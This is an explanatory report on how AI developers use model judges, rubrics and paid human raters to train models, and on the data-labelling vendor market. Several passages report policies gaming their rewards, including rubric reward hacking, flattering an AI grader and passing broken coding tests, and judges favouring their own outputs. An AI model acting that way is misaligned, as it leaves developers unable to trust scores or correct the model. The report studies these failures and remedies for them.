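AI judges have biases of their own and share some with people. Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, was severe in early judges. In a 2023 experiment by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 kept the same verdict 65% of the time when the order of the answers was swapped, and Anthropic's Claude v1 only 24% of the time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) found that the problem persists in recent models. Swapping the order of two research proposals moved the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging the two orders removes the overall lean towards one position, but the models with the largest shifts still matched experts less often, probably because a judge that can tell which proposal is better is less influenced by order.

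Model judges, like human raters, tend to favour longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) studied a popular test in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The baseline wins 50% of the time against itself by definition, but it won 64% of the time when told to be verbose and 23% when told to be concise. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 42–52%. It also brought the test's ranking of models closer to the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena.

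Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model's answers may deserve the high ratings it gives them. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from those of people and other models with 73.5% accuracy. When they trained models to recognize their own summaries better, self-preference also grew, which suggests that the models were responding to familiarity as well as quality.

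Greater capability doesn't seem to reduce self-preference and can make it worse, according to a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, found a clear case when it gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects. It grades the results by the standards it expects of human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In a November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models met the standard on any task. Models also preferred their own output to better human work, so quality can't explain the preference, at least by Epoch's standards.

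One remedy is to use a judge from a different developer, but this helps less when the policy was trained on text written by that judge or a closely related model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured models trained on such text. Much of the training data in circulation comes from a few leading models, so a judge with no connection to the policy may be hard to find.

### Errors that the judge and the policy share

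Judges from different families can also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

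Errors that the judge shares with the policy matter more in training than in ordinary testing. If a policy says that boiled eggs keep for four weeks and the judge has learned the same error, the label rewards it. A panel of five such judges gives the same label and makes it look more certain. Human raters share errors too, but a rater with a search engine has a source of information outside the model. So does a judge with a search tool, if the developer pays for the extra steps.

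A policy can also learn what a particular judge rewards, just as it learns the flaws of any other reward model. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's latest flagship, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, and OpenAI hasn't said how much AI grading it used to train the model. But it is what one would expect from a policy trained hard against an LLM judge.

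### Can models judge research proposals?

Summaries and everyday chat are easier to judge than much of the work developers now want from models. Baig and colleagues built TASTE to test whether models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four worked on each question, first scoring alone, then discussing their disagreements in pairs and revising their scores.

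Before discussion, the experts' preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, agreement was 68%, counting only judgements in which a researcher had strong confidence. The team then kept only pairs in which that researcher's scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated expert accuracy of 77%.

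The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time. The other 18 scored within the range expected from guessing. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will typically score within about five points of 50%, so one of 19 guessing models could well reach 60% by luck. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's ability is real. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% in the setting where it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both settings.

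Baig and colleagues traced part of the failure to models focusing on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told both researchers and models not to. In pairs that answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications were based on fit with the question, compared with 5% in pairs that answered different questions. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. Examples of researchers' past preferences helped some models but not others. Several models used them to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, which won't help with a new researcher.

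The way the team made the proposals may also have put models at a disadvantage, because Opus 4.6 had already graded the drafts and selected the best over several rounds. This would have removed most of the flaws that a model can easily see, leaving differences that only people noticed. TASTE is therefore a poor guide to how well models judge unfiltered proposals, but a good guide to how well they judge later in training, when a policy has already learned to satisfy an AI judge.

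Matching an expert's label doesn't necessarily mean a model is right about the research. *TASTE* analysed the researchers' discussions and attributed 17% of disagreements to someone misreading a proposal, 23% to different expectations about how an experiment would turn out, and 21% to different views of what makes research worth doing. A reader on the forum LessWrong also objected that about ten minutes per proposal isn't enough for a considered opinion, and that the models used few tokens and had no web search.

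*TasteVal* (2026) avoids some of this by using experiments with measurable outcomes. It reports that the best model beat the expert baseline at designing them, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The two results are compatible, because models can be better than experts where outcomes can be measured and still be poor at predicting experts' opinions where they can't. A third benchmark, *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), lies between the two. It has 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from papers submitted to a leading conference and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. That is a much larger sample than TASTE's, though reviewers disagree too.

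### Sending some pairs to people

A developer can combine human and AI labels in one dataset. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out which comparisons benefit most from a human label. They collected human and AI labels for about 10,000 pairs and trained reward models on many mixtures of them. They then used the results to build a model that predicts a reward model's performance from the kinds of pairs that people labelled. A developer can use this predictor to search for a promising mixture before paying for any human labels.

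The chosen mixtures of human and AI labels produced better reward models than either kind alone. The method also worked in simulations on three other datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complex. On simple prompts, the AI label was probably right anyway, and on the most complex ones, human raters may have struggled too. One weakness is that the team chose mixtures for their scores on RewardBench, and high scores there don't reliably lead to better policies.

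At the 2023 prices, sending a fifth of pairs to people and the rest to a model judge would cost about 18 cents per pair on average, compared with 67 cents if people labelled them all.

A simpler method is to send people the pairs on which the judge's preference is close to 50% or changes when the responses are swapped. But this misses the errors that the judge makes confidently, including those it shares with the policy, so people also need to check a random sample of the labels that the judge seems sure about. A useful sample can be quite small. If people agree with 80% of 400 such labels, the true agreement rate is probably between 76% and 84%.

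### Cheap and consistent, or second-hand?

The strongest argument for AI feedback is its low cost. A model judge can also label the newest policy's responses within minutes, so the labels stay on-policy, and it doesn't tire or skip the last paragraph of a response. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that for summaries and ordinary dialogue, a policy trained on AI labels is about as good as one trained on human labels.

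Consistency is a more doubtful advantage, because consistent errors don't average out. Suppose a rater is right about 75% of pairs, with independent errors, and an AI judge is right about 80% but always repeats the same errors. A majority vote of five such raters is right about 90% of the time, while asking the judge five times still gives 80%. Raters' independent errors also average out across a dataset, but the biases they share don't.

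The opposing view is that AI feedback is second-hand human judgement. The judge model learned to judge answers from text that people wrote and from earlier preference labels, so it can pass on their biases and add new ones. It also narrows the range of tastes, because thousands of raters bring different values to a question about grief or politics, while one model applies much the same values to every pair of answers. The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned almost entirely towards secular and individualist answers, and judges built on such models would probably favour those answers too.

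A model that learned from human judgements can still be better than human raters at a particular task. A judge trained on the judgements of thousands of people may be more reliable than a hurried contractor, and one that can run code or look up facts isn't limited to what the raters knew. Where an independent answer exists, as in JudgeBench, developers can measure how good the judge is without preference labels.

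Questions about tone, values and open-ended research have no objectively correct answer, so every test of AI judges on those subjects uses human opinions as the standard. Good human opinions take a long time to collect. By the schedule Baig and colleagues describe, TASTE took about 90 hours of researchers' time and produced 92 usable pairs. AI feedback can replace most human labels on familiar tasks, but a developer who stopped collecting human labels altogether could not tell when the judge and the policy had drifted away from what people want.

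### What developers disclose

Frontier developers acknowledge using both human and AI feedback but don't publish the proportions. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4 lists both human feedback and Constitutional AI. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes training its o-series reasoning models for safety using rewards from a judge model that had access to the company's written safety rules.

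Developers who release their models openly sometimes give more detail. For Tulu 3, the Allen Institute for AI had GPT-4o rate responses to produce most of the preference labels. DeepSeek's 2024 technical report on V3 describes using the model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions and attributes this approach to Constitutional AI.

As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released all its human preference data and the method used to collect it. Many new teams skip human labels and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. Some also create pairs of responses that need no judge. In Lambert's example, a model writes one poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", and another without that rule. The first becomes the preferred response to a prompt that includes the rule. The label is certain to be right about the rule, but it doesn't indicate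 which poem is better.

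## What work is left for people when models do the judging?

Developers who use models to compare responses still need people, increasingly to write the rubrics those models apply. A rubric written for one prompt can be used to grade every response the policy gives to it, whereas a preference label covers only two responses and becomes less useful as the policy changes. An expert can therefore spend hours on one rubric and still save the developer thousands of comparisons.

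Rubrics probably appeal more because they can be reused than because they are accurate, since the attorneys in *JudgmentBench* judged legal work better by comparing answers than by scoring them against a rubric.

ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article on professionals who train AI to do their jobs, also links the change to disappointment with ratings. Chatbots trained on raters' scores had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Software, with its automatic checks, was the exception. For work without them, such as financial analysis and advertising, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to define what counts as good.

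### What experts now produce

A former journalist in the article, who goes by Katya, joined a project run by the data vendor Mercor. Several hundred people were writing questions users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

| Product | What the expert writes | How the developer uses it |
|---|---|---|
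| Rubric | Weighted criteria for one task | An LLM judge grades responses against it |
| Model answer | An ideal response | The policy imitates it, or a model turns it into a rubric |
| Written reasoning | The steps from question to answer | The policy imitates the steps, or a judge looks for the step where an attempt went wrong |
| "Stumper" | A prompt that current models get wrong | Training concentrates on what the policy can't yet do |
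| Simulated company | Invented documents, messages and tasks | They fill a training environment |

A training environment is a simulated workplace or software system in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Lawyers, consultants and bankers help build some of these environments by role-playing work at invented companies, producing the slides, meeting notes and forecasts a real office would have.

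Suppose the task is to find out why two sales forecasts disagree, correct the wrong one and email the finance director. The model searches messages, opens files and edits a spreadsheet over many steps. At the end, a program checks whether the right cell holds the right number, and an LLM judge grades the email against a rubric. The developer then restores the original files so the model can try again. The experts have to keep the invented company consistent, because an accidental contradiction in the meeting notes could leave the task without a right answer.

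### How a rubric becomes a reward

For the question about how long hard-boiled eggs keep, from someone making lunches for the week, an expert might write four criteria:

- **5 points:** says that the eggs keep for about a week in the fridge.
- **3 points:** tells the user to refrigerate them within two hours of cooking.
- **2 points:** advises leaving the shells on until the eggs are needed.
- **−4 points:** suggests that the eggs are safe all day in a lunch bag without an ice pack.

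Suppose the policy gives the right storage time, recommends leaving the shells on, and adds that the eggs will be fine in a bag until evening. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The first, third and fourth are met, so the reward is

(5 + 2 − 4) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.3

Here the reward is the points earned divided by the total of the positive points, which makes rewards comparable between prompts. Without the lunch-bag advice, the same response would get 0.7.

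*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different convention. It phrases the negative criterion positively, as "avoids" the mistake, so a response earns those 4 points by not making it. The egg response would then score 7 out of 14, or 0.5. Both conventions rank responses to the same prompt in the same order, because the second only adds 4 to every response's points and divides by 14 instead of 10.

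In their experiments, the policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and training made the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. If all 16 get the same score, the policy learns nothing from the prompt. This is one reason developers pay for prompts that models fail, although the most useful prompts are ones the policy sometimes gets right.

A verifiable reward is a rubric with only one criterion, such as "the answer is 42". According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one team found that combining the two, with automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions, worked better than using either alone. Another team used rubrics to penalise bad reasoning in mathematical solutions that reached the right answer.

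### HealthBench and model-written rubrics

The best-known collection of expert rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test models on medical conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped create 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 grading criteria. GPT-4.1 grades the responses, and it agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other.

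GPT-4o scored 32% on the benchmark, and OpenAI's o3, the top scorer when the benchmark came out, scored 60%. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, OpenAI reported 0% for GPT-4o and 31.6% for o3. But averages are a poor guide to safety, and the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that worst-case performance was a third lower.

Models have since improved enough to outscore physicians on a harder version, HealthBench Professional. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) gave physicians in the relevant specialty web access and no time limit to answer its questions, but the best system, a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians, still scored higher. Physicians can therefore write a useful standard for work that a model does better than they do, at least when the work is writing answers. OpenAI cautioned in 2025 that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies, so scores like these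 don't measure clinical care.

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics like these also work as rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
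| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly beat unguided ratings, but those written by people did no better than those a model derived from a good answer. Experts could therefore supply only the answer, without also writing a list of criteria. Rubrics that the model wrote without a reference answer were barely better than having the judge compare each response with a reference answer.

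In the best-performing version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of adding up points. The developer doesn't have to choose exact weights with this method, but it is harder to see why a response got its score.

### What rubrics miss

An expert writing a rubric can only award or deduct points for things they thought of. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) added single medical errors to otherwise unchanged answers and graded both versions with the same rubric. Across HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, the errors often didn't affect the score. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high left the score almost unchanged. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 pairs from HealthBench, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

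Rubrics worked best when they named the facts to check. A separate test paired correct answers with subtly wrong ones. Detailed rubrics ranked the correct answer higher 79% of the time, counting ties as half. When the team removed the fact-checking criteria, this fell to 66%, and the share of ties rose from about 4% to 39%. Adding criteria for known types of error and looking facts up both helped, but both also flagged some of the original answers.

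Errors in a rubric do more damage in training, where the policy can learn to exploit them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with machine-written rubrics. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. Three leading models regularly regraded the policy's responses.

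The team looked at criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, all three leading models rejected 39% of these at first and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted responses that met only half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for claims the response only implied, or accepted a passage on the right topic that didn't make the required point.

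This casts some doubt on the HealthBench gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported, because they used GPT-4o-mini both as the judge in training and as the grader in the test. Their models also improved by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test, where a model can't raise its score by writing answers that appeal to a judge.

A better judge doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three leading models chose the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness and 0.9 for factual correctness. No people compared the responses, but model judges usually favour longer answers, so their preference for the shorter originals is quite convincing.

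The likely cause is that about 90% of the points rewarded including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. HealthBench's human-written rubrics were less lopsided, at 76% and 22.5%. An expert can list the facts a good answer contains but not every way an answer could be wrong. In one medical rubric that Gunjal and colleagues published, the only negative criterion penalised an omission.

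Models do not yet write very useful negative criteria. When Gunjal and colleagues removed these criteria from model-written rubrics, the trained policy scored exactly the same. They suggest that predicting a model's most common or serious mistakes takes human intuition and expertise. Developers can also watch for exploitation during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a second, stronger judge from another model family to regrade responses every 20 steps. If the two judges' scores diverge, the policy is probably learning to exploit the training judge.

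### When the automatic check is wrong

Automatic checks still depend on human judgement, because someone has to decide what they test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems taken from open-source projects. A model is given a description of the problem and the existing code, and its solution must pass hidden tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and remove the faulty ones.

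The review missed many faults. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes auditing 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5%)** rejected correct solutions over details of how the programmer wrote them. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned.
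- **Tests that were too wide (18.8%)** checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One covered three separate bugs, though the description covered only one.
- **Other faults** made up the remaining 5.1%.

The audit found faults in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so at least 16% of them were faulty. The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems, which were ones that a strong model struggled with. OpenAI also dropped the test because every leading model it examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, which suggests that the models had seen them in training.

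OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the estimate is right, the top model passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some tasks had tests that accepted incomplete solutions, and in other cases the model may have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required.

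Both benchmarks measure finished models, but developers also use this kind of test to compute rewards during training. If the test is too narrow, the model is penalised for correct work, and if it is too loose, the model learns to stop before the work is complete.

The second audit also compared how well people and models find faults. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks, while engineers working on the same flagged problems identified 249. The largest difference was in tests that were too loose, meaning that they failed to check something they should have. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

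### Fewer generalists, more specialists

In September 2025, xAI laid off at least 500 people from the team that labelled data for its Grok chatbot, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). The company wrote in an email that "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions", according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. At the same time, xAI announced that it would increase its number of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance. Miller's *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (2026) reports that the company paused that hiring in June 2026, but the article is thinly sourced.

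GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies raters to Google, laid off more than 200 people at around the same time. These cuts are weaker evidence of a move away from generalists, because some of those laid off may have been specialists. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) describes a "super rater" team of writers, teachers and others with advanced degrees. The layoffs raised concerns that the raters had helped train their replacements. Google said in a statement, reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli), that such ratings help measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

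Specialist work has grown. About 30,000 professionals work through Mercor each week, according to ifeng. Fortune (2026) found Mercor advertising for investment bankers, linguists, legal experts, astronomers and football commentators. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) calls professional AI training the one clear example of new work that AI has created.

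Simpler rating work hasn't disappeared, though. After the rubric-writing project ended abruptly, Mercor offered Katya work judging whether a chatbot had followed users' instructions and used a suitable tone. Many of the conversations seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Anthropic also still pays people to choose between responses. Developers don't publish how much of this work they use, so the evidence shows that the requirements of new jobs have changed, but not how quickly the old tasks are disappearing.

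### Will the demand last?

Data vendors argue that more capable models need more human judgement, because such models can attempt more kinds of work and someone has to define success in each. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage from AI benchmarks. Only 208 of 923 occupations have even one well-covered task.

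Mercor sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its map covers only 29 benchmarks and leaves out developers' private training data and the benchmarks that models have largely solved. Mercor calls the results provisional. They suggest that plenty is left to test, but a developer may not pay for a benchmark in every occupation, especially if skills learned in one carry over to others.

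OpenAI's experience is better evidence for continuing demand. It followed HealthBench with a harder version that had new physician-written rubrics, and was using both to assess models released in 2026. Its coding audits took experienced engineers several rounds of work, and the company now wants experienced developers to build new benchmarks from scratch. As models passed more of the tests, faults in the remaining ones had a larger effect on the results.

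Longreads, introducing the journalist Josh Dzieza's investigation of data work, argues instead that such work may keep growing overall, but any one gig lasts only until models can imitate it. Rubric writing may already be going this way. In an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, model-written rubrics matched human-written ones when the model had a good reference answer.

These two views are compatible. Suppose each new type of task employs 1,000 people for 18 months before models take it over, and a new type appears every six months. At any time, three types are under way, employing 3,000 people. If models learn each type in six months instead, only 1,000 people have work, unless new types appear three times as often. Total demand therefore grows only if developers find new uses for experts faster than models learn the old ones. So far developers seem to have done so, but vendors' growth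 during a boom in AI spending is weak evidence that they will keep doing so.

Even steady total demand may not help a particular worker. Once models have learned an accountant's tasks, the accountant can't take the next project if it needs a cardiologist.

Noticing faults that nobody has listed, such as a wrong dose that no criterion covers or a coding test that accepts half a solution, seems to be the hardest work to automate. But doing this work reduces how much of it is left. Once a clinician has added a criterion for the dose, a model can apply it to every later answer, and the clinician has to find something else that the rubric misses. How long this work lasts depends partly on the policy being trained, because training it against the new rubric can produce mistakes it never made before.

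## What does human data cost, and who sells it?

Some developers employ raters directly, as xAI did for Grok, but others buy human data from vendors, which recruit the workers and run the projects. Nobody publishes good statistics on this market. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimates that each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year. *Feeding the machine*, a feature from late 2025, gives rough insider estimates of over $10 billion a year in total, mostly from about five companies. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since five developers spending $1 billion each would account for at most half of the total.

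### From the developer to the worker

Several companies can stand between a worker and the AI developer. Katya, the former journalist who wrote rubrics for Mercor, answered an advert from a recruiter called Crossing Hurdles. According to ifeng, the advert led to Mercor's site, where an AI interviewer asked about Katya's CV. Managers on the project referred to the developer only as "the client" and never explained what the data was for. The project stopped two days after Katya started, and a manager announced a few days later that it was over. Secrecy protects the developer's plans, but it also means workers can't ask the people who will use the data what they want.

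Each subcontractor takes a share of the money. 虎嗅's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a Chinese exposé of the data trade, describes an order from a Beijing developer for 100,000 questions and answers on law, medicine and programming. The developer paid 50 yuan per item, or about $7.40. The main contractor kept nearly 40% and passed the work to a regional firm for 30 yuan per item. That firm offered it to campus agents and organisers of part-time work for 12 to 15 yuan, and the students who did the work earned 1.5 to 3 yuan, at most 6% of the original price.

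The buyer could usually check only 3% to 5% of the items, so the subcontractors did the first 5% carefully and filled in the rest with automated scripts. This works only if the buyer checks the items the subcontractor expects. In a random sample of 20 items from such a delivery, about 19 would have been filled in by script.

Western companies often send simpler work to poorer countries through online platforms and outsourcing firms. Chinese companies tend to send theirs to smaller cities at home. *Global data empires* (Wu, 2025) describes how local governments there often help run the labelling centres. Sixth Tone reports that China's internet giants chose this arrangement partly because they fear leaks, since training data can reveal a company's research plans.

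### A six-week contract

Lambert describes a typical small contract for preference data, worth about $500,000. The developer first has to find a vendor with enough workers. Vendors favour large budgets and well-known customers, and often discount the first batches to win further orders. The two sides then agree on detailed instructions and a schedule. The developer has to book specialists in mathematics or coding weeks ahead, so it can't always delay the work if its model isn't ready.

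The vendor delivers a batch each week for about six weeks. In the first weeks, the developer checks the labels for misunderstandings and the vendor corrects the raters' work. The developer usually discards more of the early batches than the later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

This schedule works only if the developer can train on each batch as it arrives. Otherwise, the developer can't tell the vendor what to change, and the labels go out of date as the policy changes. Lambert warns that a team new to RLHF may spend the final weeks collecting labels on responses from a model it doesn't trust. Written demonstrations are less urgent because they don't have to match the current policy's responses.

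Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on data that never reaches a final model. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid the customer from publishing the data, which may help explain why so few human preference datasets are public.

### What a usable label costs

Five things determine the price of a comparison that a developer can actually train on:

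cost per usable pair = hourly pay × (1 + markup) × (minutes / 60) × labels per pair / share of pairs kept

The markup is what the vendor adds to the worker's pay. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors, reports that Mercor's experts earned $85 an hour on average in October 2025, and that its markup was about 35% in early 2024. A 35% markup leaves the vendor with 26% of the price. By the second quarter of 2026, Mercor's gross margin had reached 33%, equivalent to a markup of about 50%.

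The table below uses $85 an hour for specialists and a 50% markup. The generalists' pay and both labelling times are assumptions. NVIDIA collected at least three labels per pair and kept about 70% of pairs in HelpSteer2 after removing disagreements and ties, so the last two columns use those figures. The first column keeps every pair because a single label leaves no disagreement to filter out.

| | Generalist, one label | Generalists, three labels | Specialists, three labels |
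|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour | $20 | $20 | $85 |
| Price to the developer per hour | $30 | $30 | $127.50 |
| Minutes per comparison | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Cost per pair | $2.50 | $7.50 | $95.63 |
| Share of pairs kept | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Cost per usable pair | $2.50 | $10.71 | $136.61 |
| Usable pairs for $500,000 | 200,000 | 46,700 | 3,700 |

A usable pair from specialists costs nearly 13 times as much as one from generalists, because specialists earn about four times as much per hour and take three times as long. If the developer discards half of the first two of six weekly batches, the cost per usable specialist pair rises by a fifth, to $164. With one specialist label per pair and no filtering, each comparison would cost $32, and the same budget would buy about 15,700 comparisons, though they would be noisier.

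### The main vendors

Most of the figures in this table come from Contrary Research. They cover different years, so they don't make a ranking.

| Vendor | Started as | Revenue or size | Ownership or valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Data labelling, 2016 | About $870 million in 2024 | Meta bought 49% in June 2025 |
| Surge AI | Data labelling, 2020 | About $1.2 billion in 2024 | No outside investors as of 2025 |
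| Mercor | Recruitment, 2023 | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | $20 billion in November 2026 |
| Turing | Hiring of software developers, 2018 | About $300 million a year, reported by early 2026 | $2.2 billion in March 2025 |
| Handshake | Graduate recruitment, 2014 | 18 million students and alumni on its platform | $3.5 billion in January 2022, before it sold AI data |

Meta paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI, at a price that valued the company at about $29 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI lab. OpenAI and Google, which compete with Meta, then stopped working with Scale. A vendor sees its customers' prompts and instructions, so it learns which weaknesses they are paying to fix. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* concludes that neutrality is now part of what a vendor sells.

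Surge, Mercor and others gained from the departures. Surge had already passed Scale in revenue, as The Information's *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI* describes, and its customers have included Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic.

Mercor, Turing and Handshake all began by matching people with jobs, so they could already reach specialists when AI developers started asking for them. Turing moved into AI data after OpenAI hired it to help train models to write code. Handshake followed in 2025, using its links with more than 1,500 educational institutions. Handshake's AI business now employs about 800 experts full-time, according to Huxiu (虎嗅), which is unusual in an industry that relies heavily on contractors.

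### Mercor's revenue and valuation

On 10 November 2026, Mercor's co-founder and chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025. Part of the money went to employees selling their shares. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*, notes that Mercor hasn't said how much, so the amount of new capital is unknown. Forbes estimates that each of the three founders owns 21% of the company, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026).

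NVIDIA took part in the round and is also a customer. It had paid Mercor tens of millions of dollars in a single quarter, according to 金融界's *数据标注商Mercor估值飙升至200亿美元 英伟达(NVDA.US)或参投以加码开源AI* (2026). An investor's purchases can support the revenue that justifies its investment, but NVIDIA's are a small part of Mercor's total revenue.

In July 2026, The Information reported from financial documents that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 91% of it from companies that develop AI models. According to a Chinese summary of that report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), about two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors, which would leave about $205 million of the $614 million for everything else. Foody has said that annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by 12) was over $2 billion in June. The new valuation is about ten times that figure, and about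 30 times the annualised amount Mercor keeps after paying contractors.

The Information reported that Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than in *all* of 2025, and Sacra, which researches private companies, describes the figure the same way. The Chinese summary also gives the 70%, but as year-on-year growth, which can't be right. It would mean revenue of $361 million in the first half of 2025, when Mercor's annualised revenue that October was $450 million, or $225 million over six months. The $361 million is therefore roughly Mercor's revenue for the whole of 2025, and year-on-year growth was at least 170%.

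### How a vendor can lose its business

Mercor earned only about $55 million in six months from customers other than model developers, so losing one large developer would hurt the company. Hornstein's *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear* describes this customer concentration as a risk. Developers can also switch easily. In *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, Palazzolo doubts that data startups have any lasting advantage over one another and reports that some developers, such as Anthropic, have tried many of them. Another article by Palazzolo reports that customers sometimes cut their spending and that Scale missed its revenue and profit targets for a year.

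Mercor expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to banks and other large companies, according to its fundraising material. It is also preparing for training that needs less human feedback. In July it bought Deeptune, a startup that builds training environments. Foody had already invested in Deeptune, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

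A vendor also has to keep producing new material, because a developer has little reason to buy the same data twice. *AI 数据公司凶猛*, a Chinese investigation of the industry (Huang and Wang, 2026), reports that a developer may buy 100,000 items and rework them into 300,000. If the vendor has supplied data on one branch of law, the next order has to cover another. Vendors can spread the cost of some datasets by selling them to several developers, but others are exclusive. If a dataset costs $1 million to make, an exclusive sale at $1.5 million makes a profit of $500,000, while selling it to three developers at $700,000 each makes $1.1 million. Each developer pays less, but the data gives it no advantage over the other two.

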